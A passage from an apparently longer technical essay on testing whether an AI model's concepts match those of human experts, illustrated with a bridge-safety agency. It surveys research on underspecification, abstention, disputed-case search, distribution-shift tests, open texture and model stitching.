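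A 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues calls this problem underspecification. Several rules fit the training data equally well, and incidental details of training can determine which one a network learns. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies of BERT that handled the rearranged sentences and the copies that failed lie in separate regions of low error, so they are distinct solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

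BERT is small by current standards, but the pattern also appears in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared training runs of language models adapted to transcribe speech. Across six runs that differed only in their random seed, word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on a standard test of clean speech and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection outside the training domain. Three runs of a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, differed by 0.06 points on the first test and 2.66 on the second.

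There is also evidence that larger models agree more across training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Larger models' predictions grew more alike again late in training, while the smallest models' never did. The convergence was weaker for rare words and for content words, a group that includes "sound" and "toxic", than for words like "the". *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found them highly consistent apart from a few outliers. So an overseer of a large model has some reason to expect that retraining it would give similar predictions, though those predictions need not match people's.

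### Accepting a case only when every fitting rule agrees

The most cautious response to underspecification is to consider every rule that fits the known cases and rely on a prediction only where they all agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out what this guarantees.

Suppose the engineers predict a severe crack whenever a bridge receives more than a certain amount of road salt. In the recorded cases, they predicted no severe crack for bridges that got 40 tons a year or less, and a severe crack for bridges that got 46 tons or more. Any limit between 40 and 46 tons fits the record. All of these limits give the same prediction for a bridge that gets 30 tons, and likewise for one that gets 60, so the method accepts both cases. It rejects a bridge that gets 43 tons because the prediction depends on which limit is used.

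If the engineers' real rule is one of the candidates, the method never gives a wrong answer for a case it accepts, even one unlike any in the record. If the model's rule is also a candidate and fits the same record, the engineers and the model must agree on every accepted case.

No other method with this guarantee can accept more cases. If a method accepted a case on which two fitting rules differ, its answer would match only one of them, and would be wrong if the engineers' rule were the other.

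The price is the number of rejected cases. With N candidate rules and m recorded cases, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the method accepts at least

1 − (0.69 N + ln(1/δ)) / m

of further cases drawn in the same way, with probability 1 − δ. (If there are fewer possible cases than rules, N can be the number of possible cases.) With 3,000 recorded cases, 95% confidence and 100 candidate rules, the method rejects at most 2.4% of cases. With 1,000 rules the limit rises to 23%, and beyond about 4,300 rules the formula guarantees nothing.

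Most realistic families of rules are infinite. Suppose each bridge is a point on a plane, with one measurement on each axis, and the candidate rules are all the straight lines that could separate sound bridges from unsound ones. To test a new bridge, the director adds it to the record first as "sound" and then as "unsound", checking each time whether a line can still separate the two groups. If a line can do so both times, she rejects the bridge. This is easy to compute, but El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which it rejects everything. The sound and unsound bridges lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other. Some line can separate a new point from its recorded neighbors wherever it falls on its arc, so the director would reject it with any finite record.

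The star number of a family of rules determines whether it avoids this problem however the cases are drawn. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which some rule in the family could have its answer changed on any one case without changing its answers on the others. The star number is two for rules that set a single limit on road salt, and infinite for rules that set both a lower and an upper limit. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes the known result that the share of rejected cases shrinks toward zero for every way of drawing them only if the star number is finite. With a single salt limit, the method would reject only about 16 of the first 3,000 bridges as they arrived.

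Neural networks are at the other extreme, because a large network can usually fit one more case with either label. A director who allowed every possible network as a candidate would reject nearly everything outside the record. She therefore has to restrict the candidates, and the guarantee disappears if neither the engineers nor the model follows a rule on her list. People are also inconsistent, so perhaps no simple rule will fit all of their answers. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extended the method to this situation. Under certain conditions, the extended method can match the best candidate rule on the cases it accepts, but the exact procedure takes too much computation, so the paper uses an approximation.

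### Training rules that differ on new cases

The director could train a few fitting rules that are as different as possible, instead of considering every rule that fits. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for cows and camels. In the training photographs, the cows all stand on grass and the camels on sand, so a rule based on the animal and one based on the ground both classify every photograph correctly. A photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to tell the two rules apart.

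Their method trains one network with two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer. All the heads learn to match the labels on the known cases. On a second set of cases without labels, the training pushes the heads' answers toward statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer gives little help in guessing another's. Rewarding disagreement would work less well, because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would disagree every time while using the same features.

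The researchers then rank the unlabeled cases by how much the heads disagree, ask for the right labels on the top few, and keep the head that does best.

The director could train such heads on the cases where the engineers and the bridge model already agree, with the drawings and maintenance records of unusual bridges as the unlabeled set. One head might use signs of structural damage and the other the frequency of maintenance visits. They would disagree most about a bridge that crews visit every week because it is falling apart. She would then put that bridge to the engineers and the model. If the model's answer follows the visits and the engineers' answers follow the damage, she has found a place where the agreement ends. (Medicine has a real example of this kind. In one collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in the chest, and a classifier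 could learn to recognize the drain.)

Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds. In the training images, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They scored each method on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. Their method got 82.4% of these right. A pair of separately trained networks got 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose the better of two such networks raised this only to 36.0%. Both networks in a pair presumably learned to use the background. So retraining the bridge model a few times and comparing the copies may not reveal much, even though it did for BERT.

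The method also needs few labels. On the bird photographs, four labels from the new set gave better results than two other approaches did with 128. Its results were weaker on photographs of celebrities, where it scored 55.0% on the worst group. The best competing method scored 81.1% when tuned with labels for each group, but only 40.6% when tuned without them.

Training takes roughly twice as long per step, and the director needs examples from beyond the domain. The bigger weakness is that two heads can represent only two rules. If the bridge model uses a third, the heads may disagree on different cases than the model and the engineers do.

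Asking one model the same question many times is a poor way to find out whether the question is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks whose descriptions allowed more than one interpretation. In one benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote for a task behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the setup, so this consistency did not show that the tasks were clear.

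### Searching for the most disputed cases

The director doesn't have to wait for a disputed bridge to turn up in the records, because a computer can design one. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed a way to do this for image classifiers. For two models A and B and two labels, such as 7 and 3, they give each image the score

min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

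where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if A is confident that the image shows a 7 and no 3, and B is confident of the reverse. If A gives 95% to 7 and 2% to 3, while B gives 90% to 3 and 10% to 7, the score is 0.90. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75.

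If the search finds an image on which the two models disagree, at least one of them must differ from people on that image, whatever people see in it. So nobody needs to know the right answer during the search. A failed search doesn't prove that the models agree everywhere, since it may have missed images on which they differ.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. None of the nine classifiers predicted an individual's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. The classifier that best matched people overall was a model that had learned what images of each digit look like, but several standard classifiers matched them better on the ordinary digits. A director who chose between models by their agreement with people inside the domain could easily pick the one that departs from people sooner outside it.

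The same approach works for text. For *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of sentences and asked which they would be more likely to come across. Nine language models predicted the answers about equally well when the pairs were chosen at random from Reddit, but their accuracy differed widely when the pairs were chosen because two models disagreed about them. For example, GPT-2 gave a much higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

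The researchers also altered natural sentences word by word so that a model assigned the new version at least as high a probability as the original. People usually preferred the original, and every model did worse than chance at predicting their choices. GPT-2 had matched people best overall, so even the best model's agreement with people had limits that ordinary sentences did not reveal.

Those models are old, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) found similar problems in recent image classifiers trained to withstand deliberate tampering. The study collected 10,080 human judgments of 1,008 images on which pairs of these classifiers disagreed. People labeled the images consistently, but most of the classifiers agreed with them no more often than chance. This is less serious than it sounds, because at most one of two conflicting labels can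 match people's, so the average classifier in such a test can't be right more than half of the time. The images show that the boundaries exist, but not how often an ordinary photograph falls beyond one.

This newer search needs only the classifiers' outputs. It tries different inputs to an image generator and keeps the ones that produce more disagreement between the classifiers. The resulting images look fairly natural. Both features would help an agency that can query the bridge model but not inspect it, and that is interested only in bridges that could be built.

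One of the director's two "models" is a panel of engineers, who can't assess all the thousands of designs a search may try. She needs a stand-in for the panel during the search, such as a network trained on the engineers' past forecasts, or the heads from the previous method. The engineers then judge only the final designs. If the stand-in makes the same mistakes as the bridge model, the search will miss the cases she most needs to see. She should also keep the designs the search finds separate from her random sample, because including cases chosen for being disputed would make the estimated rate of disagreement far too high.

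### Rejecting unfamiliar cases

More disputed cases may arrive once the agency is using the model, however many the director finds in advance. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for using the new cases, without labels, to choose which ones to answer.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier on the labeled cases. It then searches for a second classifier that gives the same answers on those cases but different answers on many of the new ones. If it finds one, it rejects every new case on which the two disagree and searches again among the cases that remain. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share of the new cases. This is less strict than accepting only cases on which all the classifiers agree, because it tolerates a few disagreements.

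The procedure for deciding which cases to reject has to use the new cases themselves. Suppose a spammer finds one image that a filter wrongly lets through and sends it a million times. If the filter's rejection rule was fixed beforehand, the filter will be wrong a million times. Rejectron can detect a dense cluster of new cases that a rival classifier would label differently, and reject the whole cluster.

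Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm rejects at most a share ε of cases from the original distribution. At most 2ε of the new cases are ones that it accepts and gets wrong, wherever the new cases come from. With n labeled cases and n new ones,

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n,

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For a modest family with d = 10, 3,000 cases and 95% confidence, ε is about 50%, so the guarantee is worthless. Getting it down to 1% would take about 14 million labeled cases. Some of this is the pessimism of a worst-case proof, and in a small experiment a version of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters rejected mostly capitals. But they also prove that, for some families, no method can do better than an error that shrinks with the square root of d/n. Halving the error then takes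 four times as many cases.

An alternative is to accept or reject a whole batch. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require that if such a test accepts a batch, the classifier's error on that batch is below a stated limit. The test must also accept a batch that comes from the original distribution. Each requirement may fail with a small probability.

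One of their tests compares the averages, variances, correlations and higher-order statistics of the new cases with those of the original cases. If these match closely, certain kinds of classifier that do well on the original cases must also do well on the new ones. The agency could run a test like this on next year's list of bridges before relying on the model. But the proofs assume that the original measurements follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, and for some classifiers the computing time grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

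There may also be no single rule in the family that fits both the old bridges and the new ones, and no amount of computing can fix that. Let λ be the smallest total error, over the two sets, that any one rule can achieve. No test can guarantee an error on the new bridges much smaller than λ, and the director can't measure λ without learning the right answers for some of the new bridges.

Later work has clarified when these guarantees can be achieved efficiently. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends batch testing to some neural networks whose outputs vary smoothly with their inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, rejecting whole batches is about as hard as rejecting single cases. The proof converts any method for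 batches into one for single cases, so known obstacles to efficient learning apply to both, even when the rule is only a flat boundary through the measurements. For flat boundaries, the paper avoids these obstacles by letting the learner choose cases from the original domain and ask for their labels. An agency could do something similar by asking its engineers about invented bridges as well as real ones.

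None of these proofs covers large language models, for which developers mostly rely on measures of confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains one reason these measures fall short. A threshold on confidence works well only if the model is more confident when it is more likely to be right, but in practice some wrong answers get higher confidence than some correct ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which language models were still poor at declining questions they couldn't answer reliably, and fine-tuning could make them worse at it.

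*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules that were supposed to keep the error on answered cases below 10%, with a 10% chance of failure. It applied two of these rules to two small Qwen3 models in nine unfamiliar environments, with three training runs each. The models answered between 33% and 60% of cases, with an average error of 5–6% on those. But for each combination of model and rule, the error exceeded the limit in three to six of the 27 tests, when about three failures would have been acceptable. The rules were therefore not reliable outside the conditions in which the researchers had calibrated them, which is where an overseer would want to use them.

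### When people have no settled answer

All these methods assume that every case has a right answer. Goldwasser and colleagues state this assumption and give an example of how it can fail. A filter may learn which images are illegal, but if the law changes, the old labels no longer describe what the filter is supposed to find.

Agreement between people and a model can end in two ways. The engineers may have a clear answer that differs from the model's, as with the bridge that crews visit every week, or they may have no settled answer because nobody decided how the concept applies to such a case.

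The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this second possibility "open texture" in his 1945 essay *Verifiability*. We know how to use the word "cat", but suppose an animal that looked just like one grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. We wouldn't know whether to call it a cat, and looking more closely wouldn't help. Waismann thought most empirical concepts are like this. We define them well enough for the situations we expect, but no definition covers every situation that could arise.

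Suppose an engineer designs a bridge with motors that tighten its cables whenever a heavy truck approaches. The bridge easily carries its legal load with the power on but would collapse under half that load with the power off. The agency's engineers might agree completely about the strain readings, the crack survey and the chance of a power cut, and still disagree about whether the bridge is structurally sound. "Heavier than" has the same problem when we compare an object on the Moon with one on Earth, because the object on the Moon can have more mass and still weigh less.

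The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a related problem "model splintering". An AI may learn a concept or a goal in terms of features that occur together in its original environment. When it moves to a new environment, or comes to understand the world better, those features can stop occurring together, and there may be several equally natural ways to extend the concept. Unlike Waismann, who was writing about the words people use, Armstrong worries about what an AI will do when its instructions no longer have a clear meaning. The bridge model will still produce a probability that the motorized bridge is "structurally sound", and a reader may not be able to tell from that number that the question has no agreed answer.

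The director can tell the two kinds of boundary apart by asking the engineers to suppose they knew every physical fact about the bridge. If they would then agree on whether it is sound, they disagree now only because they are missing facts, which further inspection could supply. If they would still disagree, the concept of soundness is itself unsettled. She could also reword the question. If an answer changes with the wording, that is another sign that the question had no settled answer.

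An image that means nothing to people can still mark the first kind of boundary rather than the second, because people may have a clear answer about it. In the digit experiment, Golan and colleagues let people give every digit a probability of zero. If everyone does so for a patch of noise that a classifier labels as a 7, they agree that it isn't a digit. One of the classifiers still made such mistakes after being trained on images that weren't digits. Other images were ambiguous, and where people can't settle whether a scrawl is a 3 or a 7, it makes little sense to mark the classifier wrong for choosing either.

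The theory of natural latents suggests that disagreement between indicators is an early sign of splintering. Within the domain, the strain readings and the crack survey should indicate the same value for soundness. If a new group of bridges has excellent strain readings but terrible crack surveys, or passes a load test with the power on but fails it with the power off, the old indicators no longer indicate a single latent. The director can check for such disagreement without knowing which indicator to trust.

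Her next step depends on which kind of boundary she has found. If the engineers and the model give clear but different answers, she can leave those bridges out of the domain and, where possible, wait for the outcome to show which was right, which may well be the model. If the engineers have no settled answer, no outcome will show which answer is right, and the agency has to decide. It might rule, for example, that a bridge is sound only if it can stand with the power off. That would make the meaning of "structurally sound" more precise than it was when the engineers made their earlier forecasts, so she would need new forecasts from them to find out whether the model's concept matches it.

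## Testing the match by connecting one model's layers to another's

The safety director could compare predictions again if the engineers made new forecasts, but predictions are only indirect evidence about the variables inside the model. If she has access to the model's internal activity, she can also try stitching, which means feeding the output of one network's early layers into another network's late layers. If the second network still performs well, its late layers can evidently use the first network's representation.

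Stitching requires two networks, so the director would have to use a stand-in for the engineers, such as a network trained to reproduce their forecasts.

### How to connect two networks

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Let A be the bridge model and B the stand-in. The director cuts both networks at some layer. She keeps the part of A before the cut, which turns a bridge's records into a representation, and the part of B after the cut, which turns a representation into forecasts. The two networks arrange their numbers differently, so she puts a small connecting map s between them. She trains s while keeping everything else fixed, and then measures the stitching penalty:

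penalty = min over s of L(B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early) − L(B).

Here L is the error on new cases, ∘ means the part on the right feeds the part on the left, and the minimum covers all the maps she allows. If B alone gets 5% of cases wrong and the best stitched network gets 6% wrong, the penalty is one percentage point. The penalty is negative if B's late layers do better with A's representation than with B's.

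The result depends heavily on which maps she allows. A powerful map could learn to do the work of B's early layers itself, so researchers normally use an affine map, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant. It also matters what the map learns to do. The director could train it to make the stitched network give the right answers, to reproduce B's own forecasts, or to reproduce B's representation at the cut by minimizing the average of

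‖s(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖².

Reproducing the representation is usually the strictest of these tests, because the map must match even the parts that hardly affect the forecasts. The inputs matter too, because a map fitted only to ordinary bridges may fail on unusual ones.

### From image classifiers to language models

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers and called the resulting hybrids "Franken-CNNs", after convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier. The later layers came from AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of test photographs on its own. When they connected another network's early layers to it without a trained map, the error was over 99%. With a trained map and early layers from a similar network trained on the same photographs as AlexNet, the error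 was 43% when the cut was at the first layer and 50% at the fifth. Early layers from a network trained to recognize places gave 43% at the first layer but 65% at the fifth. The first layers seem to be interchangeable, and the later ones more specialized.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to test whether all good networks end up with similar representations. When two networks differed only in their starting weights, replacing one's early layers with the other's lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The drop was at most about five points when one network had learned its representation from labeled images and the other from unlabeled ones. Early layers trained on 25,000 images even improved a network trained on 10,000. To check that the map alone couldn't explain these results, the researchers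 stitched in an untrained network with random weights, and accuracy fell sharply, especially at late cuts. When they retrained all of the second network's late layers instead of training a small map, they could no longer distinguish a trained network from a random one by the result.

They also trained a network only to tell animals from objects. The first half of its layers worked about as well in a ten-category classifier as the classifier's own first half. A stitch at an early layer can therefore succeed even if the first network never learned the finer concepts.

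In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected pairs of language models from the same family by training affine maps to reproduce one model's representation from the other's. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller's early layers into larger | Larger's early layers into smaller |
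|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When GPT-2 small's layers feed into GPT-2 medium's, the loss is 3.08, well above the larger model's 2.77 but almost exactly what the smaller model achieves alone. The higher loss may reflect the smaller model's weakness more than any mismatch between the two, so the director should compare a stitched network with both of the models it was built from.

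Chen and colleagues also moved individual features between models, which is closer to what an overseer needs. They trained linear probes on the smaller Pythia model for eight yes-or-no classification tasks, then mapped the larger model's representation into the smaller model's and applied the probes there. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. The director could similarly train a probe for soundness on one model and use it on another. But steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to make it respond in a different language, transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. So good average results don't guarantee that a particular concept will transfer. The conditions were also favorable, because the two models in each pair had learned from the same data.

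### Colors, birdsong and noise

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small image classifiers stitched well even when the map connected a late layer of the first network to a much earlier layer of the second. They suspected that the map was finding a representation that happened to give similar results but differed from the one the second network's later layers normally receive.

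Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) turned this suspicion into a serious objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They colored the backgrounds of handwritten digits, then trained one network to recognize the digit regardless of color and another to recognize the color regardless of digit. They stitched the color network into the digit network using images in which every digit had its own color, such as red for 0 and green for 1. At every point where they tried joining the two, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

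The color network might still have passed along information about the digits' shapes. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network on plain patches of color and stitched it into a classifier of gray digits, using only color patches to train and test the map. The digit classifier was 99% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on color patches at every cut. The researchers also replaced the first network's representation with clusters of random noise, one for each category, and tried networks trained on different data. The table gives some results for larger networks, with accuracy at six cuts from earliest to latest. "ImageNet" is a network trained on a standard collection of photographs. "Stylized" is one trained on versions of those photographs with altered textures, so that it had to rely on shape.

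| Source → receiving network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise clusters → ImageNet | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet (10 categories) → birdsong | 15% | 19% | 25% | 46% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58% | 59% | 62% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 11% | 11% | 18% | 30% | 45% | 49% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues favor the explanation that the representations were well clustered. Suppose A represents sound bridges near the point (1, 0) and unsound ones near (0, 1), while B's late layers classify points near (3, 1) as sound and points near (−2, 5) as unsound. The matrix with columns (3, 1) and (−2, 5) sends each cluster to the right place, whatever A used to form the clusters. Swapping the columns would make B label every sound bridge unsound. Smith and colleagues similarly stitched a digit classifier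 to itself so that it labeled each 7 as an 8, which worked especially well when they cut the network at a late layer.

A stitch at the last cut may not test the second network at all. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves that if everything after the cut is linear, a linear stitch can do as well as a new linear classifier trained on A's representation. The stitched network's error then depends only on A. The birdsong network's only success was at such a cut, just before its linear classifier.

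The objection is somewhat less damaging to a claim that covers only one domain. If every 0 is red and every 1 is green, the color determines the digit. That is all concept match requires, so the stitch is right about that domain. But it does not show that the two networks detect the same thing. If crews visit only unsound bridges, a latent for visits will stitch perfectly into a network that uses damage, and the director could not tell from the result that visits and damage may not go together at other bridges.

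Some of the failures also depend on training the map with labels. Random noise corresponds to no image, so there is no response from the second network for the map to reproduce. A map trained to copy the network's answers also couldn't turn 7s into 8s. The director can avoid these cases by training the map on B's forecasts or representation instead. But that would not help with the color network, because its clusters on those images correspond to the right digits.

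A failed stitch is hard to interpret too. There may be no simple map, or the training may just not have found one.

### Tests that catch more differences

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose checking which differences A ignores. They start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until A's representation at the cut is almost the same as for a real photograph. If B relies on the same features as A, it should also respond the same way to both images. The researchers train the map on these altered images, with B's response to each as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary photographs.

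Suppose A uses only maintenance visits. For each real bridge, the director can write an imaginary record with the same visits as the real record but very different damage. A processes both records identically, but B's forecasts for them differ. A map trained to give B's forecasts for the imaginary records will therefore give the wrong forecasts for the real ones.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. They connected it to itself, to a second training run, to a network that had first learned from unlabeled images, and to a network whose training images contained colored pixels that gave away the category. With ordinary stitching, even the pixel network agreed closely with the classifier at late cuts, whether the map learned from labels, the classifier's outputs or its representation. With the altered images, the pixel network's agreement quickly fell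 to chance when the map learned from the classifier's outputs or representation. The other networks' agreement fell less, in the expected order.

The check can be too strict when the models are needed only for a limited domain. The altered images start as noise and need not resemble photographs, so two networks could fail it because they treat strange images differently, even if they match on every image anyone would want to classify. The director could restrict the search to records that a real bridge might have. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard of similarity for judging such tests.

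*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) recommends stitching in both directions and keeping the lower score. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if B's late layers are as good as possible and the map can be any function, A stitches into B without loss exactly when A's representation contains all the information about the task that B's does. Even then, B may still not stitch into A without loss. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers, they found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

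To test for a concept match, the director mainly needs to stitch from the AI to the human stand-in. A bridge model that splits soundness into fatigue, corrosion and worn bearings can still match the engineers' concept, but it would get a lower two-way score because no stitch can recover all three from the stand-in's single variable. Two-way stitching also doesn't answer Smith and colleagues' objection, since they successfully stitched the color and digit networks in both directions at some cuts.

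Almudévar and Ortega tested the same networks on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 and on 20 broader groups of those categories. The networks were at least as similar on the broad task as on the fine one, except in a few cases that Almudévar and Ortega attribute to noise in training. In theory, a stitch that works perfectly for detailed predictions also works for any coarser version of them. The director should therefore stitch for the full range of strain readings and crack counts, not just for a yes-or-no verdict, because a latent with only two clusters could easily supply that verdict.

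Insulla and colleagues also work out how much a mismatch between representations can cost. Let R be B's own mean squared error, and E the squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts B's representation from A's. Let κ be the most that B's late layers can magnify a difference between two representations. Then

stitched error ≤ (√R + κ√E)².

With R = 0.04, E = 0.01 and κ = 1, the stitched error is at most 0.09. With κ = 10, the bound rises to 1.44, which is probably too high to be useful. E depends on kernel alignment, a way of comparing which inputs two networks treat as similar. Close alignment therefore guarantees a good stitch if κ is modest, though networks can stitch well without being closely aligned.

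A more demanding test replaces only part of the second network's activity. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns a rotation for each network that separates the activity driving its behavior from the rest. The researcher copies the behavioral part from one network into the other and checks whether the second network now behaves as the first one's state would require. The test is run in both directions and within each network, and the worst result is the score.

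Grant compared partial swaps with ordinary stitching on small networks trained to count symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Stitching was nearly perfect even when the map could pass on only two dimensions, while partial swaps needed about four. An ordinary stitch overwrites the whole representation, so it needs only one usable representation for each answer, whereas a partial swap has to work alongside whatever else the network is representing.

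The director could copy soundness from bridge 12 into the model's representation of bridge 40. The forecast should then match that of a bridge with bridge 40's span and climate but bridge 12's condition. This would expose a two-cluster trick more easily than replacing everything at once. But if visits and damage always go together in her examples, she still couldn't tell which of them she had copied.

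Grant also tried the method on copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that were fine-tuned to be either toxic or nontoxic. Toxic copies matched each other better than they matched nontoxic ones, but nontoxic copies did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones. An overseer who suspects a model is toxic would therefore do better to compare it with known toxic models than with known nontoxic ones. The experiment used only three copies of each kind, so this result is preliminary.

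### Stand-ins for people

Suppose the bridge model stitches into the stand-in with almost no penalty. The stand-in's late layers can then produce something close to the engineers' forecasts from the bridge model's representation. The director can conclude that the representation contains the engineers' concept of soundness only if she also assumes that the stand-in uses that concept. She trusts the stand-in because its predictions match the engineers', but she already had the same evidence about the bridge model, so the original problem now applies to the stand-in.

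In practice, a copy can lose concepts that its predictions don't require, as when one of the distilled bird classifiers lost attributes such as beak shape. A stand-in trained only on strain and crack forecasts might likewise have no variable for whether a bridge is sound, in which case a perfect stitch into it would be misleading.

The director can make the stand-in more informative by training it not only on the engineers' forecasts but also on their judgments of soundness, the repairs they would choose, and their answers to questions such as how likely a girder is to fail if it already has a deep crack. It would be harder to build a network that reproduced all of these on new bridges but lacked anything like the engineers' concept. She should also build a decoy, a second network trained to follow a rule that the engineers reject, such as judging bridges by maintenance visits. If the bridge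 model stitches equally well into both, the test can't distinguish the two concepts.

In some cases the engineers could write the stand-in themselves. Grant's method builds on distributed alignment search, which compares a network with the variables in a hand-written causal model. The engineers might write down that soundness affects strain and cracks, that climate affects only cracks, and by how much. The director would then look for a part of the bridge model's activity that, when swapped between bridges, has the effects the engineers' causal model predicts. She wouldn't have to guess what the stand-in's variables mean, because the engineers would have named them. Their causal model may be simpler than the way they judge bridges, so she should check its forecasts against the engineers' own.

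People can also take part in some of these tests directly. The director can search for two realistic bridge records that the bridge model represents almost identically at a given layer, and ask the engineers to forecast both. If they consider one bridge sound and the other dangerous, that layer has lost a distinction they make, and no map can restore it. She can also ask what they would forecast for bridge 40 if it were as sound as bridge 12, and compare their answers with the model's forecasts after the swap. I would trust these comparisons more than a stitch into a copied network, because the engineers supply the answers themselves.

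Brain recordings might one day provide a closer link. Grant cites work by Sexton and Love (2022), who fed transformed neural recordings into a trained vision model. This makes a person the first half of a stitch, but nobody can easily do the reverse and write a network's activity into someone's brain. Grant simulated this limitation with two small networks, one of which the method could record but not alter during training. Adding a training target taken from earlier recordings with the right behavior gave better results in the blocked direction than ordinary stitching did. Checking those results still required altering that network, which in a person would mean stimulating the brain. Agencies are also a long way from being able to use recordings of engineers judging bridges.

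### Running the test inside and outside the domain

The director should first set aside some bridges inside the domain for testing, and she needs several groups of bridges outside it, including some where visits don't track damage. Before stitching, she has to check that the stand-in predicts the engineers' forecasts in every group. If it no longer does so for bridges in extreme cold, stitching into it for those bridges gives no evidence about the engineers.

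She then trains the map using only bridges inside the domain, freezes it, and measures the penalty in each group. An affine map between two representations of 1,000 numbers each has about a million adjustable values, so several hundred bridges are far too few to train it without strong restrictions. Training the map to reproduce the stand-in's representation requires no labels, so she can add as many realistic invented records as she likes, but the bridges she set aside should be real.

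If the frozen map fails outside the domain, she can train a new one there and test it on other bridges from the same group. Suppose the bridge model represents each bridge as (wear, cold), and the stand-in represents it as (wear, −2 × cold). In a mild climate cold is always zero, so the training cases can't determine how the map should treat it. The frozen map will probably fail in a cold climate, but a new map can learn the factor of −2. In that case the two networks share the concept, but the original domain was too narrow to show how to translate it. If the stand-in instead represents (wear, road salt), and road salt varies independently of wear and cold, no map can recover it from them, so the new map fails too.

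A new map that works is weaker evidence than a frozen one that keeps working, because the director has fitted a different translation to the new cases. If she needs one map for mild climates and another for cold ones, she has to know which to use for each bridge, and she has no evidence that either works in a climate she hasn't tested.

The director can also test which information the stitched network uses. Athanasiadis and colleagues moved the telltale pixels between categories and measured how much the agreement dropped. She could swap the maintenance logs of similar bridges, leave their damage records alone, and compare how much the stitched network's forecasts and the engineers' forecasts change. Engineers may reasonably give the logs some weight, so their forecasts may change too. But if the stitched network's forecasts follow the logs and the engineers' follow the damage, a low penalty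 on ordinary bridges came from the correlation between logs and damage.

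## Testing the match by comparing patterns of similarity

Comparing patterns of similarity doesn't require a stand-in for the engineers, because people can judge which things are alike. If the engineers think bridge 12 is much more similar to bridge 40 than to bridge 7, the director can check whether the model's representation of 12 is also closer to its representation of 40 than to that of 7. She doesn't need to train a connecting map or know what any of the model's variables stand for.

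### Scoring the comparison

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts with the distance between every pair of items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The director makes one list of distances from the engineers' judgments and another from the model's representations, then correlates them:

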